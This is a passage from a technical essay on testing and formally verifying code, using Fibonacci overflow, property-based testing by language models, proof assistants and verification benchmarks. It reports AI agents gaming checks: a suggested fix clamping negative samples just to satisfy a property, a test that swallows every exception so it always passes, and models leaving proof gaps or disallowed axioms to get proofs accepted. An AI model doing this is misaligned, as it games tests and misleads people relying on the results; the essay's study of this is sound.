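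Even when the sum is computed in unbounded integers, the recurrence check fails only where the latest addition overflowed. f(94) is wrong, but it equals the sum of f(93) and f(92), so the check passes. This also complicates shrinking. The check fails at 108 but passes at 107, so a tool that only tried the next smaller number would report 108 instead of 93, the smallest failing input.

Floats cause the same problem. `fib_float` satisfies the recurrence for every n if the check also uses floats, but fails at n = 79 if the check uses unbounded integers. Checking Cassini's identity in floats produces false alarms instead. The MATLAB bug report described earlier was one such false alarm, because its determinant is the left side of the identity.

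The range of inputs matters, as it does with held-out tests. If `max_value` is 50, `fib_int64` passes all four exact checks. Leaving out the limit doesn't solve this, because Hypothesis could then draw numbers so large that the loop would never finish.

All four properties also hold for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, which is the Fibonacci sequence shifted by two places. Two example tests, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, rule it out. These two values and the exact recurrence define the whole sequence, but a property test checks the recurrence only for the values of n it samples. Showing that the recurrence holds for every n requires a proof.

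### Answers with certificates

Testers usually check properties before anyone relies on a program. A program can also return a certificate with each answer, evidence that lets the user check that answer. The user can then detect a fault on an untested input as soon as it produces a wrong answer.

*Computing big, certified Fibonacci numbers* (Cook, 2026) describes a program that returns a Fibonacci number f with a certificate the user can check. A whole number f is a Fibonacci number exactly when 5f² + 4 or 5f² − 4 is a perfect square, so the certificate is the square root r. For f = 55, r is 123, and the user checks that 123² = 5 · 55² + 4 without needing to know how the program found either number. The check must use unbounded integers, because overflowed values of f and r can satisfy the same equation modulo 2⁶⁴.

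The certificate proves that f is a Fibonacci number, but not that it is the nth. To check its position, the user can compare f with φⁿ/√5, the closed form before rounding. Each Fibonacci number is about 1.6 times the one before, so a rough comparison is enough. From n = 2 on, any Fibonacci number within 20% of φⁿ/√5 must be F(n). For large n, the user can compare logarithms, since φⁿ eventually overflows a float.

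The sign in the equation also gives some of this information. The term is +4 for even n and −4 for odd n, though both work for f = 1. For larger f, an answer shifted by one place has the wrong sign, while an answer shifted by two places has the right sign but is about 2.6 times too large.

Cook also uses r to correct an imprecise answer. He takes the r whose square is closest to 5f², where f is the approximate answer, then calculates the exact Fibonacci number from r. This works only if the approximation is within about 0.2 of the true value, although Cook writes that it need not be very accurate. If f is 56 instead of 55, for example, r comes out as 125. The method then needs 125² + 4 or 125² − 4 to be divisible by 5, and neither is. The certificate check still rejects 56, because no r satisfies the equation for it.

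A reader commenting on the post reports that an exact integer recursion is faster than the closed form, taking 42 milliseconds compared with 709 for n = 10 million on the reader's machine. The recursion needs no guard digits, so a search for speed could favour it without losing precision.

### Bugs that model-written properties have found

Developers write fewer property tests than example tests, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Early attempts to have language models write property tests had limited success. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, tried this on 40 functions from ten Python libraries, and their best method captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

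*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used an agent, Claude Opus 4.1 working in a coding tool, for the whole job. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties, and wrote and ran Hypothesis tests. When a test failed, it decided whether the code or the test was wrong, then reported the bug or revised the test. On 933 modules from 100 Python packages, it wrote 984 bug reports at a cost of $5.56 each.

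The researchers had the model score the reports, then reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged 28 valid (56%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 16 worth sending to the maintainers. The false-alarm rate among all 984 reports may be higher than 44%, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. A stricter scoring scheme worked better, and 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid.

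One of the valid bugs was a numerical error in NumPy's `wald` function, which draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values. The agent found that the function sometimes returned negative ones. The cause was cancellation, a loss of precision that can occur when subtracting two large, nearly equal floats. The digits they share cancel out, and the remainder may be mostly rounding error. Random output is awkward to compare with stored answers, but it is easy to check that no value is negative. The maintainers acknowledged the bug and merged a patch.

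Hypothesis reduced the failing input to a mean of 100 million. That was the lowest mean the generator could produce, so it doesn't show where the fault begins. One fix the agent suggested was to replace negative samples with zero, which would satisfy the property but leave the other samples as inaccurate as before.

Another report concerned a function in the dateutil library that calculates the date of Easter. The agent expected a Sunday every time, but one option returns dates in the older Julian calendar, and the maintainers said the behaviour was intended. The test in the agent's report ignores every exception, including the one Python raises when a check fails, so it passes whatever date the function returns.

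Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including PyTorch and the database PostgreSQL. Its tests produced 627 distinct failures. They examined 30 of these and judged nine to be real errors (30%, with an interval of 17% to 48%). The 30% isn't comparable with the 56% above, because the 56% covers reports that the agent had filtered and a model had ranked.

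They sent 180 bug reports to maintainers, but 44 duplicated reports by others. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and not yet responded to the rest. One of the nine real errors in their sample resembles the Fibonacci case. PyTorch's function for a family of Hermite polynomials, where each polynomial follows from the previous two, violated its documented recurrence. Another test found an error in `cronnext`, a program that lists when scheduled jobs will run. For a job due every second day of the week starting on Sunday, it also listed midnight on Monday.

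Properties can also help a model while it writes code. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a program and another proposes five properties for it. The system discards any property that contradicts the example tests supplied with the task, then tries the program on 64 generated inputs. If the program violates a property, the first model receives that property and the shortest input that violates it. That model can revise the program up to five times.

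LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems, and the table shows the percentage solved, as judged by hidden tests. Self-Debug is an earlier method in which a model corrects its own code.

| Model | First attempt | Self-Debug | With properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

With DeepSeek-R1-32B, 25.3% of the first attempts ran but gave wrong answers. The property checks exposed about half of these. The others, 12.6% of all first attempts, violated none of the properties.

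### Weak properties and narrow generators

A property can hold for every correct program and also for many wrong ones. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) includes a Fibonacci test by Claude Sonnet 4 that only requires the result not to be negative, so a function that always returned 0 would pass.

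Even so, this test found a fault that the model's example tests missed, which is that HumanEval's reference solution is too slow for large n. The property test drew n up to 100 and ran out of time, while the example tests stopped at 35. The property test would probably also catch `fib_int64`, which returns negative numbers at n = 93, 95, 96, 97 and 99. If the tool drew 100 values of n uniformly at random from 0 to 100, it would have a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one of these. A much stronger property tested only up to n = 50 would find nothing wrong with `fib_int64`.

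Example tests also found some faults that property tests missed. Tanaka and colleagues tried both kinds of test on 16 HumanEval tasks with faulty reference solutions. Each kind detected 11 of the faults, and together they detected 13. In one task, the property tests used only n ≥ 1, while the example tests included zero and negative numbers, which exposed the bug.

Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked models to expose them with property tests based on the documentation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and the weakest found 42.1%. In a sample of missed bugs, 31% were missed because the generator's range excluded the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% because the test generated such inputs but discarded them as unsuitable. The researchers chose bugs that a property could expose, so these percentages don't apply to bugs in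 general.

The instructions also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, but 39.3% when asked just for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug.

Reducing false alarms can hide a bug. Maaz and colleagues tell their agent to treat extreme inputs that violate unstated assumptions as false alarms, and to narrow the generator to exclude them. An agent that noticed `np.int64` in the code might decide that n must stay below 93 and exclude the inputs that expose the overflow. Excluding them would be right only if the specification also required n to be below 93.

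### When the property repeats the code's mistake

If one model writes both the program and the property, the same misunderstanding can affect both. He et al. call this problem a "cycle of self-deception" in tests that a model generates for its own code. They argue that properties are less vulnerable because checking an answer is easier than producing one. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote correct programs for 63%, while its checks were accurate for 87%. On the hard problems, the figures were 32.4% and 76.5%. Tanaka et al.'s results also suggest this, since they excluded 7 of 146 property tests as faulty, compared with 48 of 468 example tests.

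Overflow is an exception to this argument. The Fibonacci recurrence is a very simple property, but a model that writes a C function with 64-bit integers may well use the same type in the check.

Having a different model write the properties is one possible remedy, but there is little evidence that it helps. He et al. paired DeepSeek-R1-32B with three testers. DeepSeek solved 76.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it tested its own code, 76.1% with Qwen3-30B as the tester, and 74.9% with Qwen2.5. They take this as evidence that the method works without shared biases. The results also show no benefit from an independent tester, although that may be because the other two testers are weaker models.

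In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues found that between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed their unit tests failed a model-written property test. On one benchmark, MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed held-out tests still failed. The researchers had several models test one another's programs and concluded that self-testing did not explain their results. These percentages are not error rates for the programs, because a property test can itself be wrong. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures revealed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

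Independent authors can still share a habit, such as using 64-bit integers by default. A more direct remedy is to plant faults in the program and see whether the property test detects them. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) does this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, using 44 kinds of change. For four of the contracts, every model's properties either would not run or detected none of the faults. When the prompt included two worked examples, more properties ran, but they detected no more faults.

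PROBE, a system described in *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses an agent to try to write a wrong program that satisfies the property. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy "the result is not negative", and one that returns the Fibonacci sequence shifted by two places would satisfy the four Fibonacci properties. Each such program shows an error that the property does not rule out. The researchers report a mutation score 9.79% higher than that of earlier methods, and developers have confirmed 45 bugs that PROBE found in widely used libraries.

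A tester can use `fib_int64` as a planted fault for a Fibonacci property test by running the test on it instead of on `fib_exact`. The test should fail. If it passes, the check may be using 64-bit arithmetic, or the generator may not have drawn an n that exposes the overflow. Running the check directly at n = 93 will show which.

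## What does a formal proof settle, and what does it leave open?

A formal proof shows that a rule holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody would think to test, whereas a property test checks the rule only on the inputs it samples. The proof can't show that the specification matches what the user wanted, or that the computer behaves as assumed in the proof.

Proving a program correct starts with writing its specification in a formal language. The specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the required output. For the Fibonacci function, the precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is that the result equals F(n). The proof is a chain of steps from the program's text to the postcondition, and a checker accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

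In Lean, a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, instead turn the program and its specification into logical conditions. A solver then tries to prove these automatically. This saves work, but the user has to trust the solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

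### Proving the Fibonacci loop

Here is the loop from `fib_exact` again, with a counter i added:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b, i = 0, 1, 0
    while i < n:        # invariant: a == F(i), b == F(i + 1), i <= n
        a, b = b, a + b
        i = i + 1
    return a
```

The comment states a loop invariant, which is true before the first round and after every round. The proof is by induction. At the start, i is 0, a is F(0) and b is F(1), so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds at the start of some round. The round replaces a with b, which is F(i + 1), and b with a + b, which is F(i) + F(i + 1) = F(i + 2). After i increases by 1, the invariant holds again. The loop stops when i = n, so a is then F(n).

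The proof also has to show that the loop stops. The loop stops because n − i falls by 1 each round and the loop ends when n − i reaches 0. Without this part of the proof, a program that ran forever would satisfy the postcondition, since it would never return a wrong answer.

None of these steps depends on n being small, so the loop is correct for every n ≥ 0 over unbounded integers. Dafny's integers are unbounded by default. An exercise from its tutorial, copied in Debian's *fib.dfy*, proves a similar loop correct with three short invariants and no mention of overflow.

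With 64-bit integers, the induction breaks at a + b. The machine's addition gives F(i + 2) only if that number fits in the type, so the proof needs a limit on n. The limit is one step lower for the loop above, which computes one term ahead, than for a loop that starts from F(1) and stops at F(n):

| Integer type | No overflow in the loop above | No overflow in a loop that stops at F(n) |
|---|---|---|
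| Unbounded | every n | every n |
| Unsigned 64-bit | n ≤ 92 | n ≤ 93 |
| Signed 64-bit | n ≤ 91 | n ≤ 92 |

Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* works through the unsigned case with a loop that stops at the Fibonacci number F(n). The specification defines F over unbounded numbers, while the program uses unsigned 64-bit integers. The precondition requires F(n) to fit in 64 bits, so n ≤ 93. At first Verus reports two errors: an unproved postcondition and a possible overflow in the addition.

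Invariants like those above remove the first error but not the second. Verus can establish that F(n) fits, but not that the earlier terms do. That requires a separate proof by induction that the sequence never decreases, meaning F(i) ≤ F(j) whenever i ≤ j. The case i = j is immediate. If i < j, the induction hypothesis gives F(i) ≤ F(j − 1), and F(j) is F(j − 1) plus a nonnegative number, so F(i) ≤ F(j). With this lemma, Verus accepts the program.

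A program can instead handle overflow itself. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* includes another version that accepts every n its input type can hold and returns either a number or `None`. The specification allows `None` only when F(n) is too large for 64 bits, so a program that always returned `None` would fail verification.

Verus rejects any operation on ordinary program variables that might overflow, even if the program never uses the result. A signed version of the loop above would therefore fail verification at n = 92, although `fib_int64` returns the right answer there. If the language defines overflow as wrapping, a proof can allow an overflow whose result is never used. In *Demo*, a course example about fast exponentiation, one variable may overflow in the last iteration. The proof still succeeds because the invariant describes that variable only while iterations remain.

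Lean has both unbounded integers and fixed-width ones that wrap, so what a Lean proof establishes about overflow depends on how the program is represented. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translate Rust so that every arithmetic operation returns either a value or a failure. One of their programs reverses the digits of a signed 32-bit integer and must return 0 if the result doesn't fit. Reversing 1,534,236,469 gives 9,646,324,351, which is too large, so the right answer is 0. The specification reverses the digits using unbounded integers, so it can check whether the result fits in the program's 32-bit type. Claude Opus 5.5 proved the program correct in about two minutes, adding about 150 lines of Lean.

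For `fib_float`, an exact postcondition is provable only up to n = 78, because the next Fibonacci number has no exact float. For larger n, the specification has to allow some error, and the proof has to bound it. No term is negative, so if a and b each have a relative error of at most e, their exact sum does too. Rounding the sum adds at most 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, to the relative error. By induction, the relative error after n steps is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ at n = 1,476, so the function meets a tolerance of one in a billion up to that point.

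The closed form is harder to prove correct because its accuracy depends on a power function in the system's mathematical library. A proof would have to cover that function too or assume a limit on its error. Some rules of ordinary algebra also fail for floats. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results, so a proof cannot assume that regrouping a sum leaves it unchanged.

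### A proved search and a broken sort

Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry and discarding half the list each time. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported an overflow bug in that program and in the version he had written for Java's standard library, where the bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years.

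The faulty line computes the middle position as `(low + high) / 2`. In a list of 1.5 billion entries, numbered from 0, if the number is in the upper half, the second round has low = 750,000,000 and high = 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which exceeds the 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647 and wraps to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative position, so Java throws an error. Bloch puts the threshold at 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, but when numbering starts at 0, as in his Java code, the smallest list that can fail has 2³⁰ + 1.

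Bentley's argument holds for integers of unlimited size, where the average of low and high always lies between them. A proof for 32-bit integers would have revealed the error, because it would have had to show that low + high stays within the 32-bit limit, which the sum can exceed. The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces an intermediate result larger than high. Bloch's first fix for C still added two signed numbers, and C leaves signed overflow undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

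In the second case, by contrast, an attempted proof exposed a bug that years of use had missed. TimSort is the default sorting method in Python, Java and Android. Tim Peters developed it for Python in 2002 and Bloch later ported it to Java, according to the University of Groningen's *colloquium computer science s. de gouw*. In 2015, de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to verify the Java version with a tool called KeY. They couldn't, because TimSort had a bug, which was also in the Python version.

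TimSort divides a list into sorted stretches, or runs, and stores their lengths in a small array until it merges the runs. According to a comment in the code, each run is always longer than the next two put together. If that were true, the lengths would grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so 40 places would be enough for any Java array.

But after adding a run, the code checked the rule only for the last few lengths. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. Now 80 is more than 45 + 30, so it stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule, and the code doesn't check that far back. De Gouw and de Boer's team built an array of 67,108,864 entries that needs 41 places, and Java crashed when sorting it. Random testing would almost certainly never produce such an array. The repair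 checks one more length, and the team proved with KeY that the repaired version doesn't have this bug.

### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine language models on thousands of vericoding tasks, in which a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

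| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model reached them. Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus comes from integer types, because a Verus proof has to account for overflow. The tasks in the three languages also differ somewhat.

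Two earlier Lean benchmarks cover more of the work. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately or in combination. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the model 161 descriptions in English. For each, it must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference.

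All of these scores are now out of date:

| Benchmark | What the model has to produce | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Program and proof | 15.3% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proofs | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest | Proof only | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The newer Verina score comes from *P³* (2026), which has an agent plan the program and the proof together. The same model without that method already reached 68.8%. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) obtained the CLEVER result in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* by giving coding agents Lean tools and more time.

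VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming contest problems in Rust, published in May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 13.95% with a single attempt at each Verus proof. Serbanuta and colleagues restated the specifications for a Lean-based tool built by their employer and let agents submit each proof up to 40 times. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Moving to Lean and allowing repeated submissions both changed the task, so the jump from 14% to 100% doesn't measure progress between models. But when the researchers reran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

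There is also some evidence of progress beyond short contest problems, on real projects that depend on large libraries. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved 72 lemmas that had no previous Lean proof, all in under two hours. It proved nine out of ten on the first attempt.

### Specifications that prove too little

A proof is only as useful as its specification. If the specification for a Fibonacci function only rules out negative results, a program that always returns 0 is provably correct. A contradictory precondition is worse, because every program then meets the specification. For example, no input satisfies a precondition that requires n to be over 93 and F(n) to fit in 64 bits.

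Such mistakes are common even in expert-prepared benchmarks. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80. Many of the references were too loose. On the entries with sound premises, the agents succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases, so most of the failures in the table above came from the benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that changed in translation between languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) re-tested Lean tasks from the same benchmark and left out six of its nine subsets because of their specifications.

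One remedy is to test the specification. VeriContest includes correct input-output pairs, along with altered pairs that a correct specification must reject. This applies the idea of planting faults to the specification instead of the program. Serbanuta and colleagues could check 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications this way. For the other 349, they relied mainly on reviews by an AI agent, which found no errors.

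A proof can also contain gaps. Lean lets the user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Verus accepts `assume(false)`, from which any statement follows. These are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted may leave them in. Bursuc and colleagues therefore searched solutions for such tricks and stopped models from changing the specification. Axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, can also leave gaps. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a run with Claude Opus 5 that solved all 100 tasks by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 once proofs with disallowed axioms were excluded.

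The proof also assumes that its precondition holds. The verified Fibonacci function is correct for n ≤ 93, and Verus checks that limit wherever verified code calls the function. Nothing enforces the limit when ordinary Rust code calls it. With n = 94, a release build, where integers wrap by default, would return 1,293,530,146,158,671,551 instead of 19,740,274,219,868,223,167.

### Bugs outside the proof

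In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, over about two months and 660 working sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems says that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original data. (Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but the library has further proofs about the compression format.)

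*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude attack the library with fuzzers that April. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified Lean code, but they found two bugs outside it. The first was an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps to 23, and the program tries to read n bytes into the 23 it reserved. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if it lists its contents as that large.

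The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, and crashed when it ran out of memory. The fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory faults, and Lean's design already prevents many of those in unproved code. The clean result is therefore weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The proofs add a guarantee that the decompressed data is right, which these fuzzers didn't check.

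Cryptographic code has had similar trouble. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, criticises libcrux, a library that CE Labs makes and advertises as formally verified. In late 2025, libcrux produced wrong keys and signatures on some processors because of a fault in an unverified substitute for a processor instruction. Symbolic Software then found a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs, another CE Labs library. The code compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter would wrap to zero and the code would reuse values that must never repeat. An attacker could then recover parts of the messages. An attempt to prove that incrementing the counter can't overflow would have failed.

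The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, the release notes for Lean (2026) reported a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a search that keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to, for the same reason that searches find flaws in evaluators. A second, independently written checker makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, although the one mentioned in the release notes had also recently had a bug.

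### Cheap proofs and expensive decisions

The argument that machine-written proofs change the economics of software depends on their price. Formal verification has been rare because it took far more human work than programming. For example, a component that generates random numbers for an Amazon privacy service needed over 12,000 lines of proof, according to a presentation on industrial uses (Lean, 2026). At about a dollar per proof, people could verify many small functions that nobody would have paid to verify before. Prices are still falling. Serbanuta and colleagues re-proved all the VeriContest theorems for about a third of the cost by letting a cheaper model try each one first.

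Proof would also suit evolved programs, because the search can run first and only the winner then has to be proved. At $1.20 per program, that would cost $1.20 instead of the $1.2 million needed to prove every candidate in a search of a million. Evolved programs are often longer than contest solutions, so the real cost would be higher. A failed proof attempt also leaves the user unsure whether the program is wrong or the proof is just hard to find.

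A verifier would catch some errors without any special effort from the specification's author. Verus and Dafny, for example, require a proof that every list access is within bounds. The load balancer that crashed with 8 experts would fail that check, because its loop reads 20 entries from a list that may be shorter.

The counterargument is that writing the specification is still the hard part. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92% of the descriptions but correct specifications for only 48%. That gap has probably narrowed, since the agents in Sosso and colleagues' study judged their own specifications valid for 87% to 99% of CLEVER's descriptions. Many of these still didn't match the reference, sometimes because the description allowed more than one reading. When the researchers asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions, it produced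 290, of which 15 were equivalent to the reference. Even if a better model lists the readings, the person who wants the program still has to choose one.

For many evolved programs, nobody knows how to write the full specification. A user could prove that a transaction scheduler includes every transaction exactly once and finishes within a certain number of steps. But the search selected the program for good schedules on typical workloads, and "typical" has no formal definition unless someone supplies one. A proof can replace tests for the first two requirements, but schedule quality still has to be measured on workloads that the search never used.
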